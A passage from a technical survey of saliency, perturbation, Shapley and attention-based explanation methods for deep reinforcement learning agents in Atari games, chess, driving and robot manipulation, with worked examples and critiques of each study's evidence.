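| DeepLIFT (black reference) | 2.0, 0.6, 0 | Saturation, at low cost | Choice of reference, dependence on the network's construction |

### Attributions that guide a driving agent's training

Most of these methods are applied to agents after training, but *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepLIFT during training. The agent steers a small robot car in Duckietown, a platform of model roads, by setting the speeds of two wheels. It learns entirely in simulation and then has to drive on physical model roads with different lighting, textures and background.

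A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies the appearance of the simulation at random. Yao and colleagues instead try to vary the parts of the image that don't matter for driving:

1. They train a teacher with ordinary domain randomisation and freeze it.
2. For each simulated image, DeepLIFT scores every pixel's contribution to the teacher's wheel commands. Adding up the absolute scores over colours and wheels, then rescaling, gives a map 𝒜 between 0 and 1.
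3. A Fourier transform splits the image into waves. The researchers change the strength of the waves, which mostly affects lighting and texture, but not their alignment, which carries the shapes of lanes and obstacles.
4. They blend the altered image I^F into the original I, mostly where the teacher's attribution is low:

$$\tilde{I} = I + (1 - \mathcal{A}) \odot (I^F - I)$$

A new agent, the student, trains on these images. It earns the usual reward, with extra penalties when its actions or its own DeepLIFT maps differ from the teacher's. DeepLIFT suited this because it gives pixel-level detail with little computation. Yao and colleagues considered Grad-CAM too coarse and thought integrated gradients required more computation.

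The researchers tested each agent ten times per map and task. These are the average distances travelled over three simulated and two real maps:

| Agent | Simulation, lane following | Simulation, obstacles | Real, lane following | Real, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 6.96 | 7.10 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Domain randomisation (teacher) | 9.95 | 9.58 | 3.49 | 2.81 |
| DeepLIFT-guided (student) | 11.04 | 11.06 | 9.95 | 9.86 |

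On real roads, the student drove about three times as far as its teacher. Its small gains in simulation are harder to interpret. On one simulated map, the agent without randomisation travelled 10.95 and the student 11.39, but the student also strayed more than twice as far from the centre of the lane. It may have travelled further there only because it took a wider line around the same circuit.

The large real-world gain may not be due to the attributions, because Yao and colleagues compared three complete training methods and did not include a student trained with the same Fourier changes but a random or uniform map. The student also had a teacher to stabilise its training, which the other two agents lacked. The method also assumes that the teacher relies on relevant cues. If the teacher relied on a misleading cue in the simulation, the map would protect that cue from alteration, and the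 penalties would push the student to rely on it too.

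## Perturbation-based methods: changing the image and watching the output

Perturbation-based methods only alter the image and compare outputs, so they need no derivatives or access to the inner layers, and they also work on programs that are not neural networks. For example, Iyer and colleagues' object saliency removes one object at a time. Other versions differ in which parts they hide, how they fill the gap or which output they compare.

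### From grey squares to blurs

One of the earliest perturbation-based methods, occlusion, slides a solid grey square across the picture and records the classifier's output at each position. Abhishek and Kamath report that when Zeiler and Fergus tested it, the probability of the correct class fell as the square covered more of the object. The classifier was therefore using the object and not just its surroundings.

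A grey square also adds a colour and four edges to the picture. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* gives the example of a square that increases a classifier's confidence that the picture shows an elephant. The square's colour also affects the result, as the background colour did for object saliency.

The paper therefore blurs a small region instead of covering it. Its agents receive one 80-by-80 frame at a time and keep a memory of earlier frames. The procedure for one frame is as follows:

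1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Choose a location and blend the copy into the frame around it. The mask M is a soft round spot, strongest at the centre, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

3. Run the network on the altered frame, leaving its memory of earlier frames as it was.
4. Compare the raw action scores u, which the network computes just before the softmax, and take half the squared change:

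$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I')\rVert^2$$

5. Move five pixels along and repeat until the grid covers the frame, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the picture.

The researchers used raw scores because action probabilities gave less sharp maps. They describe the blur as adding uncertainty about position. A blurred Pong ball is still there, but the agent can no longer tell exactly where it is. But blurring the middle of a plain area changes nothing, so a large stretch of empty road could score close to zero even if the agent relied on it.

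A patch with a single brightness value cannot be blurred, but it can be painted black. Doing this to each patch in turn lowers the three-patch agent's output by 2.0, 0.6 and 0. Squaring and halving these changes gives scores of 2.0, 0.18 and 0. Squaring shrinks the paddle's score from 30% of the ball's to 9%, so weaker influences fade from the map. It also removes the sign of the change. With several actions, the formula adds up the squared changes for all of them, so a perturbation that raises every action's raw score equally can look important even though it leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

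### Policy maps and value maps

The same agents also estimate the state value, and the researchers made a second map by replacing the action scores with V:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

The policy and value maps often highlighted different regions. In Space Invaders, the policy map first highlighted one alien. When the agent fired at it, the value map highlighted the same alien, presumably because a reward was coming. In Breakout, the value map highlighted fairly little until the agent began to tunnel through the bricks. Within 20 frames it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames.

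The maps also helped diagnose weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to follow the corridors they had cleared of dots and ignore the ghosts and Pac-Man. The researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Their interpretation of the Pong agent is less well supported. The agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. While the agent set up this shot, the map showed little besides the agent's paddle, and afterwards it showed the ball. The researchers conclude that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. But the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that had the ball's course stored in memory would produce much the same map.

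They did test the memory separately by shrinking its values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledge that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

### Agents with planted hints

To check the maps against a known answer, the researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. These pixels encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most probably choose. New agents learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames. Control agents learned the same task with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

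The saliency maps did separate them, in all three games tested. The researchers then showed 31 students clips of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| | Cannot tell | Agent with useful hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

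The correct answer is the control agent. Without maps, 67.7% of the students thought that the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the ball, while with maps the same percentage named the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that the method can find a strong cue in an unexpected place, but weaker evidence about people, because every student saw the plain clips first and no comparison group watched them twice. The hints were also an easy case because they were separate from everything else on the screen. The opponent's paddle in Delfosse and colleagues' Pong experiment was also a misleading cue, but viewers expect a Pong agent to look at it.

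### SARFA: scoring only the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object that these maps highlight things that have little to do with the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, White plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so both the Atari formula and object saliency mark it as important.

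Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's share of a softmax over the Q-values:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat a) - P(s', \hat a), \qquad P(s, \hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Here â is the chosen action and s′ is the altered state. Relevance K is high when the alteration leaves the *other* actions in the same proportions. SARFA applies a softmax to those actions alone, measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the results after and before the change, and sets K = 1/(1 + D). The final score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either quantity is low:

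$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent plays the first. The table shows what happens when removing a piece changes these values in three different ways.

| Effect of removing the piece | New Q-values | Object saliency | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move loses 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
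| The second-best move gains 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

SARFA correctly ignores a piece that affects all moves equally, which object saliency cannot do. Its relevance term is meant to suppress pieces like the one in the last row, but here it hardly lowers the score. Perhaps it shouldn't, because a piece that keeps another move from being as good as the chosen one is arguably part of the reason for the choice.

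The softmax also makes the scores depend on the scale of the Q-values. Wang and colleagues found such a small gap between the Q-values of the two best actions in Seaquest that a softmax over those two gives about 51% and 49%. Even a change that reversed their order could therefore have a very small Δp.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each, with or without a map of the solution move chosen by the chess program Stockfish. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map, 72.4% with a SARFA map, 40.8% with a map based on the Atari formula, and 24.6% with an object-saliency map. The paper's text describes object-saliency maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures. A bad map can apparently be worse than no map. But highlighting the pieces involved in a solution gives the player a hint, so the study provides little evidence about how Stockfish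 found the move.

SARFA only removes pieces, so it cannot show that an empty square was important, although empty squares often matter in chess. It also removes one piece at a time, so it can miss pieces that matter only in combination.

### Hiding many regions at once: LIME and RISE

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random combinations of regions. It first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For each altered picture, let zᵢ be 1 if region i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs, counting pictures close to the original more heavily through a weight w:

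$$\min_{c}\; \sum_{z} w(z)\Big[f(z) - c_0 - \sum_i c_i z_i\Big]^2$$

The coefficient cᵢ is the region's score. When the hidden patches are black, the three-patch agent's output is exactly 2.0 for a visible ball plus 0.6 for a visible paddle, so LIME recovers (2.0, 0.6, 0). A real network's output is rarely an exact sum like this, and a linear fit may describe it badly. LIME also can't score anything smaller than a superpixel, so if a superpixel contains both a small ball and its background, they share one score.

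Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without both the superpixels and the fitted model. They multiply the image by many random masks Mᵢ and give each pixel λ the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The masks start as small grids of zeros and ones. The method enlarges them smoothly and shifts them by a random amount. This avoids sharp edges and requires fewer masks than hiding each pixel independently.

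RISE scores are easy to misread because even a patch with no influence gets a score equal to the average output over all masks. If each patch of the three-patch agent is visible half the time, this average is 1.3. The ball then scores 2.3, the paddle 1.6 and the irrelevant score display 1.3. Only the differences from the average, (1.0, 0.3, 0), are meaningful. With a limited number of masks, irrelevant pixels also get slightly different scores by chance.

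### Shapley values

Like object saliency, any method that hides one thing at a time can give two interchangeable pellets a score of zero each. Shapley values solve this by considering every combination. For n features and a function v(C) that gives the output when only the features in the set C are known, feature i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

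Here F is the set of all features. If features are added one at a time and each is credited with the change it causes, a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Each pellet comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have the majority needed to win a vote, so each party has a Shapley value of one third.

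Shapley values are the only way to share credit that meets four conditions. The conditions are that the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable features get equal scores, features that never change anything get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of the scores for each. For the three-patch agent with black replacements, the patches do not interact, so the Shapley values are (2.0, 0.6, 0).

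The number of combinations doubles with every added feature. Three patches have 8 combinations, and a 16-by-16 grid of patches has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, so any method for images has to use a sample or an approximation.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to predict the agent's action probabilities from incomplete information, and another to predict the Shapley values directly. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, they could compute the exact values, and the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also stabilised on versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, without needing many more updates. However, nobody can check the accuracy on those larger versions, and images have far more than 36 features.

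### What a Shapley value explains about an agent

The answer depends on whether v measures the agent's behaviour, its return or its estimate of that return. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right, but both routes to the destination are equally long. At the second, the sign points left, and turning right would take the car off the map.

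At the first junction, knowing the sign raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the sign gets credit for the car's *behaviour* but not for the *return*, which would have been the same after a left turn. At the second junction, knowing the sign raises the expected return from 4 to 9, and the sign gets credit for both behaviour and return.

To explain the return, the calculation hides features only in the state being examined and lets the agent act normally afterwards. Beechey and colleagues' earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), treats credit for performance as an addition to credit for choosing the best action, and plots the two side by side. *BXRL* (2026) points out that a feature can be central to how the environment works and still have a return-based value of zero, if knowing it would not help the agent choose better.

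### What to put in the gap

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods, including occlusion, LIME, RISE and Shapley-based ones, by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to examine and how to summarise the effects. They created more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices. The first choice is the most troublesome, because a network needs a complete input, so the removed part must be replaced with something.

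Every option has a cost:

- A constant colour can create new shapes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier.
- A blur adds less, but may also remove too little, because good classifiers can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. In the three-patch agent, a blur that dimmed the ball from 0.8 to 0.6 would have no effect at all.
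- Removing an object can produce an impossible state, such as a chess position without a king or a game of Pong without a paddle.
- Values borrowed from other states look natural one by one but may not fit together.

Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible states by averaging the agent's behaviour over states that it visits and that share the known features. Covert and colleagues favour the same approach and argue that only it is consistent with the axioms of probability. But averaging this way can credit features the agent never uses. The car in the road-sign example follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Because each distance occurs with only one arrow, either one is enough to predict the turn, so the arrow and the distance share the credit equally.

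This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what a network relied on. With realistic replacements in Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle would get nearly equal credit whichever one the agent followed. Finding out which one it followed requires separating them, which almost never happens in the game but did in Delfosse and colleagues' unrealistic screen. Unrealistic images therefore seem unavoidable for this question, so it is sensible to try several replacements and distrust any result that depends on one of them.

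### The cost in forward passes

A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. A blur map on the 16-by-16 grid takes 257 forward passes, one for the original frame and one for each location, so a video of a 2,000-frame episode takes about half a million passes. That many is manageable for a small Atari network, especially since a computer can process many altered frames at once.

Larger networks and more thorough methods take much longer. Agarwal, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Explanation Learning*, report that RISE usually uses around 5,000 masks, and they measured 8 to 20 seconds per photograph on a single graphics card. They cut this to under 2 seconds by training a reinforcement learning agent to choose which squares of a 7-by-7 grid to hide, though one version of that agent first needed 10 million training steps. Abhishek and Kamath cite a method that fills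 gaps with realistic samples and took 70 minutes per image. More careful replacement is slower, which is one reason some researchers train a network to produce masks instead.

### Perturbing a robot's inputs while it works

All these methods measure the output at a single moment, whereas Kim and Park measure whether the robot still finishes its task. Their method, IMPACT-VLA, treats each kind of input in each phase of the task as one feature, for example "the wrist camera during phase 2". The four kinds of input are the images from each of the two cameras, the robot's body position and the instruction, and each task has three to six phases. To hide a feature, they replace the input with an average image, an average body position or an empty instruction.

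The output v is the robot's success rate, and the scores are Shapley values estimated from 128 random orders. A task with five phases has 20 features, so the estimate takes 2,688 simulated runs (128 × 21), while an exact calculation would take more than a million. In artificial test problems with known exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

Kim and Park then tested the rankings on the 30 manipulation tasks by hiding the top one to five features, and by hiding everything else. Higher scores are better in both columns:

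| Ranking based on | Success lost when top features are hidden | Success regained with only top features |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Hiding one feature at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The third row is the closest equivalent of a blur map, and it did clearly worse than the first. Some of that gap is expected, because the test measures task success with the same average replacements that produced the Shapley values. Still, the result suggests that what changes the robot's next movement is an imperfect guide to what the task depends on. The first row's advantage over hiding one feature at a time was clear only in the second column, where all scores were low.

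The choice of replacement had a limited effect on the ranking. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey images, blurs and noise, and the rank correlations between the results ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Because the exact scores varied more, they advise relying on the rank order. The study covers one robot policy in simulation and takes its phases from a single successful run of each task. It also treats a whole camera view as one feature, so it can show that the wrist camera mattered during the grasp, but not which object in the view mattered.

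Some inputs could stand in for each other, like the two pellets. In pairs that Kim and Park picked for showing signs of this, the later input added an average of 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when the earlier one was hidden. Picking pairs this way probably exaggerates the difference, but it persisted on average when Kim and Park measured 38 pairs again with fresh runs.

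## Attention built into reinforcement learning agents

An agent with a built-in attention layer produces an attention map as it acts, without a backward pass or altered copies of the image. Designs differ in how much of the image the layer lets through.

Soft attention multiplies every location in the input by a weight. The output changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient-based training can adjust them. Hard attention keeps a few locations and discards the rest. A small change in the scores that determine which locations are kept usually leaves the selection unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow and designers need another way to train the agent.

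### Weighting the convolutional features

The simplest design adds a small module to an ordinary agent. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, start from the standard Atari network, whose convolutional layers reduce the screen to a 7-by-7 grid with a list of features F at each position. Their module takes this grid, computes one number g for each position, makes it positive and multiplies the features there by the result:

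$$w_{ij} = \log(1 + e^{g_{ij}}), \qquad F'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,F_{ij}$$

The weighted grid then goes to the layer that combines all the positions. The weights do not have to add up to 1, as softmax weights do.

Nikulin and colleagues display the weights by drawing each position's receptive field, the area of the screen that its features depend on. Larger weights make the field brighter, and brightness adds up where fields overlap. In the standard network, each receptive field is 36 pixels wide on an 84-pixel screen, so the maps are very coarse. A second version with smaller receptive fields gives much crisper maps. But to fit it into memory, the researchers had to sum the features over all positions, which loses much of the information about where things are, and the agent played worse.

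In Breakout, the crisp version's attention moved to the end of a tunnel through the bricks as soon as the tunnel was complete. The coarse version's attention settled on the upper part of the screen after several bricks there were gone, and stayed there when the ball moved away. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that the crisp agent has learned that tunnelling is a good strategy, while the coarse one has no concept of a tunnel and just aims where it has hit before. They did not test either interpretation. In Seaquest, attention gathered around the oxygen bar when oxygen ran low, and the submarine rose to refill. Another Seaquest map showed a weakness in the agent, which ignored targets in the top part of the screen.

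### Queries from the agent's memory

In Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the attention weights also depend on the agent's memory. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, produces four queries from its memory from the previous step. A separate vision network turns the current frame into a 27-by-20 grid. Each grid position has a key K of 8 numbers and a value V of 120 numbers. The agent appends the same vector S to both, which has 64 numbers that encode the position using cosine and sine waves.

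Each query has a part that it compares with the content of the key and a part that it compares with the position. The attention map A and the answer a that leaves the layer are

$$A_{ij} = \underset{ij}{\text{softmax}}\big(q^{\text{what}}\!\cdot K_{ij} + q^{\text{where}}\!\cdot S_{ij}\big), \qquad a = \sum_{ij} A_{ij}\,[V_{ij}, S_{ij}]$$

A query whose "where" part is zero can find a ghost anywhere in the maze, and the position numbers in the answer then give the LSTM its location. A query whose "what" part is zero retrieves whatever is at a given position. The LSTM receives the four answers, the queries, the last action and the last reward, and the agent computes its policy and state value from these. One display shows a map for each query, and a second colours each map red where content dominated the score and blue where position did. In the racing game Enduro, one query scanned the horizon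 for cars and then tracked them, mostly by content. Another covered the area in front of the player's car, mostly by position.

Two patterns of attention recurred across games. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention ran from the player's character along possible routes through the maze, and when a route contained a ghost, the agent took another. In the second pattern, which Mott and colleagues call a tripwire, the agent acted when an object crossed a point it was attending to. In Space Invaders, attention rested on a spot on each side of the ship, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, attention first spread around the ball, then narrowed to a point on its course, and the paddle moved once the ball had passed that point.

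Tripwires are the best candidate for something that attention shows and a blur map cannot. A tripwire may be on plain background, which a blur leaves unchanged. A gradient map might mark it, because a bright pixel appearing there would change the output. But the researchers identified tripwires by watching the agent play, and did not test whether suppressing its attention to the spot made it dodge later.

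In their one experiment on a changed screen, they pasted a picture of a fish into Seaquest frames at a time and place where none appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot could not destroy the picture, so the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent reacts to fish rather than following a memorised schedule, but an agent without attention might well have done the same.

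### Passing on only a few patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, use hard attention. Their agent steers a car around a track seen from above (CarRacing) or dodges fireballs in a room (DoomTakeCover). For each frame, it does the following:

1. Cut the 96-by-96 screen into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide.
2. Compute a 529-by-529 matrix of attention weights, in which each row adds up to 1. Row i shows how patch i distributes one vote among all the patches.
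3. Add up each column to get the votes that each patch received, and keep the ten patches with the most.
4. Send the positions of those ten patches, 20 numbers in all, to a small LSTM that chooses the action.

The controller never receives the contents of any patch, not even the selected ones. The display shows the ten patches in white. Because gradients cannot train the selection, the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many settings of the agent's 3,667 parameters and moves towards those that score well.

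In CarRacing, the selected patches lay mostly along the edge of the road and moved to a bend before the car turned. In DoomTakeCover, they covered fireballs, walls and the panel at the bottom of the screen, which Tang and colleagues suspect the controller used as a fixed point for judging distances. The agent also coped well with changes to things it did not select. A new floor texture in DoomTakeCover lowered its score only from 1,125 to 1,120, while the score of an agent that used a learned summary of the whole screen fell from 959 to 218. But when the researchers drew a second road beside the real one in CarRacing, the car crossed over and drove on the second one.

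Later designs select larger units than patches. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes a method that chooses among objects outlined by a general-purpose segmentation model. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) presents an agent that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions, describes each region by 11 numbers for features such as size and shape, and passes on the position of only one region. In CarRacing, the agent usually selected the smaller area of grass, which tends to lie in the direction of the next turn.

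### Separate maps for action and value

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build separate policy and value maps into the network. Their agent is a version of A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a state value together. Shared layers with a memory process the screen, then the network splits into a policy branch and a value branch. Each branch computes a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 at each position, and multiplies its own features by it:

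$$F'_{\pi} = F_{\pi} \odot M_{\pi}, \qquad F'_{V} = F_{V} \odot M_{V}$$

In Space Invaders, the value mask covered all the remaining invaders. As the agent destroyed them, the mask shrank and the estimated value fell. The policy mask covered the invaders that the agent was about to shoot and the area around its cannon. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask moved to the remaining pellets shortly before the agent went to eat them.

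### What the layer does to game scores

Nikulin and colleagues and Itaya and colleagues each compared their agents with the same network without attention. The first two columns of figures give Nikulin and colleagues' averages over five training runs, using the coarse version. The last two give Itaya and colleagues' results from the best of five runs for each design.

| Game | Standard network | With weighting module | A3C | A3C with both masks |
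|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 28,341 | 27,671 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 662 | 640 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,573 | 5,314 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 2,728 | 6,702 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 18,532 | 19,213 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | – | – |
| Fishing Derby | – | – | 32.1 | 34.3 |

The layer lowers scores little in these tests and sometimes seems to raise them. The gains are less certain than they look, because the Space Invaders average of 9,359 has a standard deviation of 13,230. Some other attention designs lower scores much more. Nikulin and colleagues tested two modules based on earlier work, which scored 701 and 583 on BeamRider, about a tenth of the standard network's score.

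On 57 games, the attention agent built by Mott and colleagues had a median score of 407%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. An agent without memory had a median of 285%, and one with an LSTM had 45%. But both of those agents had a different, deeper vision network, and Mott and colleagues did not run their own agent without attention, so these scores do not isolate the effect of attention. The results also varied widely by game. In Battle Zone, the attention agent scored 2% and the memoryless one 152%.

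A more controlled experiment on seven games changed only where the queries came from. The median score was 541% with queries from memory and 275% with fixed queries. Mott and colleagues report that fixed queries clearly lowered scores in six games, though their final scores for one of the six, Enduro, are tied. In Seaquest, fixed queries did far better, scoring 1,436% against 28% for queries from memory. The experiment supports producing queries from memory in most games, but it doesn't measure the effect of attention itself.

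Tang and colleagues' agent cannot be compared with a version that lacks patch selection, because its controller receives only the positions of the selected patches. Their agent scored 914 in CarRacing, while a conventional agent with over a hundred times as many parameters scored 865. Pinto and Tavares reran the patch-based agent with a smaller training budget and got 889, compared with 910 for their own agent.

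### Do other methods find the same things?

Mott and colleagues checked their attention maps against the blur method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They let the agent play for more than 200 frames, then made a policy blur map and a value blur map of the last frame. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy blur map was brightest around the player's character and matched one of the four attention maps. The value blur map matched another, which ran along the routes ahead.

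This is useful support because a blur map measures how blurring the input changes the output, which attention weights do not measure. But it only compares pictures by eye, with no measure of agreement over many frames.

The researchers ran the same analysis on the memoryless agent without attention. Its value blur map highlighted mainly the score display, whereas the attention agent's map had highlighted the routes. They conclude that attention allows a more comprehensive analysis of what an agent uses. A simpler reading is that the two agents rely on different things, since the method was the same for both. The blur map also found the routes in the attention agent, so attention maps are not needed to find them. The attention maps did, however, separate the routes from the other things the agent used.

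### Are built-in maps faithful by construction?

One reason to trust these maps is that the weights help to compute the action, so changing them can change what the agent does. Itaya and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing each policy mask M with 1 − M during play. Average scores fell by more than 90% in all six games. In Breakout, the average fell from 640 to 1.8, close to random play. However, the inverted masks also gave the later layers combinations of features they had never received in training, which could lower scores whether or not the original masks marked the right places. A comparison with shuffled masks would have helped to show whether scores fell because of these unfamiliar combinations or because the original masks marked the right places.

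Attention weights are not a reliable explanation just because they take part in the agent's computation. People who look at an attention map assume that the agent used the bright regions and ignored the dark ones, and either assumption can be wrong.

Hard selection gives the best guarantee about the dark places. In Tang and colleagues' agent, the contents of a discarded patch cannot reach the controller at that step. But the patch still votes on which others to keep. Suppose the ball, paddle and score display of the three-patch agent each distribute one vote, and only the winner's position goes to the controller:

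| Voter | Vote for ball | Vote for paddle | Vote for display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Paddle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Display | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.4** | **1.3** | **0.3** |

The ball has the highest total, so it is selected. If the display changes and its votes become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the totals become 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3, and the paddle is selected instead. The display has changed what the controller receives, even though the display itself was never selected.

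An agent can even steer by a region that its attention discards. Tang and colleagues trained new CarRacing agents with random noise in place of the grass. The selected patches were always noise and never road, yet the agents scored 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. The most likely explanation seems to be that the noise patches showed the controller where the road was not. Someone relying only on the attention map would conclude that the agent ignored the road.

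Hard selection guarantees much less about the bright places in a map, because the controller can ignore what it receives. In DoomTakeCover, Pinto and Tavares's one-region agent never selected the fireballs. It followed the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. The patch-based agent, whose maps highlight fireballs, scored about the same (959 against 931, with overlapping margins of error). Pinto and Tavares suggest that its controller may also rely mainly on regular movement. If so, its maps show fireballs that barely affect its decisions. They have not tested this, but freezing the fireballs' coordinates would be an easy way to do so.

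With soft attention, a location's contribution to the output depends on its weight, the content that the weight multiplies, and what later layers do with the result. Suppose a soft layer gives the ball, paddle and display weights of 0.5, 1 and 3, and their contents count for 4, 0.6 and 0 in the output. Their contributions are then 2.0, 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct output of 2.6, but the attention map shows the irrelevant display as brightest and the ball as darkest. Nikulin and colleagues' design allows this mismatch because the layer after the attention module treats each position separately and can amplify one with a low weight. Mott and colleagues' design makes the mismatch harder because it adds all the positions together, so unneeded content with a large weight would dominate the sum.

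To test whether the agent uses the dark parts of the attention map, they also set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the others and let the agent play. Its score was 88% of the original in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, all within about one standard error of no change. This is good evidence that the agent gets little from positions with very small weights, at least in these four games.

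A position in the grid is not a place on the screen, though. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, work out how far a map can be displaced when someone simply stretches the grid over the image. In the standard Atari network, neighbouring receptive fields are 36 pixels wide but start only 8 pixels apart, while each stretched cell is 12 pixels wide. If m is the number of the cell, from 0 to 6, and l is a pixel's place within the receptive field, from 0 to 35, their formula becomes

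$$D = \tfrac{2}{3}\,l - 4m$$

The error D can reach 24 pixels on an 84-pixel screen, which is enough to highlight the wrong object. Nikulin and colleagues avoid this displacement by drawing whole receptive fields, but the resulting patches are large and overlap.

To tie each attention weight to one block of pixels, Pham and Cangelosi put the attention layer after convolutions whose windows do not overlap, and add the usual overlapping convolutions after it. They built this design into two kinds of agent and applied the first kind to 57 Atari games. A weight still doesn't show how much its block contributes.

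Memory further weakens the link between where an agent attends and what its decision depends on. In Mott and colleagues' vision network, each position also receives information from its neighbours at the previous step. Information can therefore travel about 8 pixels (one position) per step, so after ten steps a bright position on the attention map may hold information from 80 pixels away. The LSTM above the attention layer also has memory, so the agent can move the paddle based on a ball it attended to a moment ago while the map highlights something else. The same problem arises with hard selection whenever the controller has memory. It also arises in *FoAViS* (2026), an image model that learns where to look while it learns its task. The model receives sharp detail only around its chosen point, but a spatial memory keeps information from earlier fixations, so its answer need not depend on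 the latest one.

An attention layer must also process a region before it can suppress it. In Seaquest, Itaya and colleagues pasted a full oxygen gauge onto the screen just before the submarine would have refilled its oxygen. The policy mask immediately stopped highlighting the gauge. The submarine kept rising for two frames and then dived again, so the gauge seems to have changed the agent's behaviour even though the mask did not highlight it.

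### The cost of redesigning the agent

Shi and colleagues object that attention cannot explain an agent that has already been trained. The obvious answer is to retrain the agent with attention built in, which is practical for a small game-playing agent. Pinto and Tavares's agent, for example, trained in 36.5 hours on an ordinary processor. Attention also adds parameters, which Echchahed and Castro list as its main drawback, though Nikulin and colleagues' module adds only 9%.

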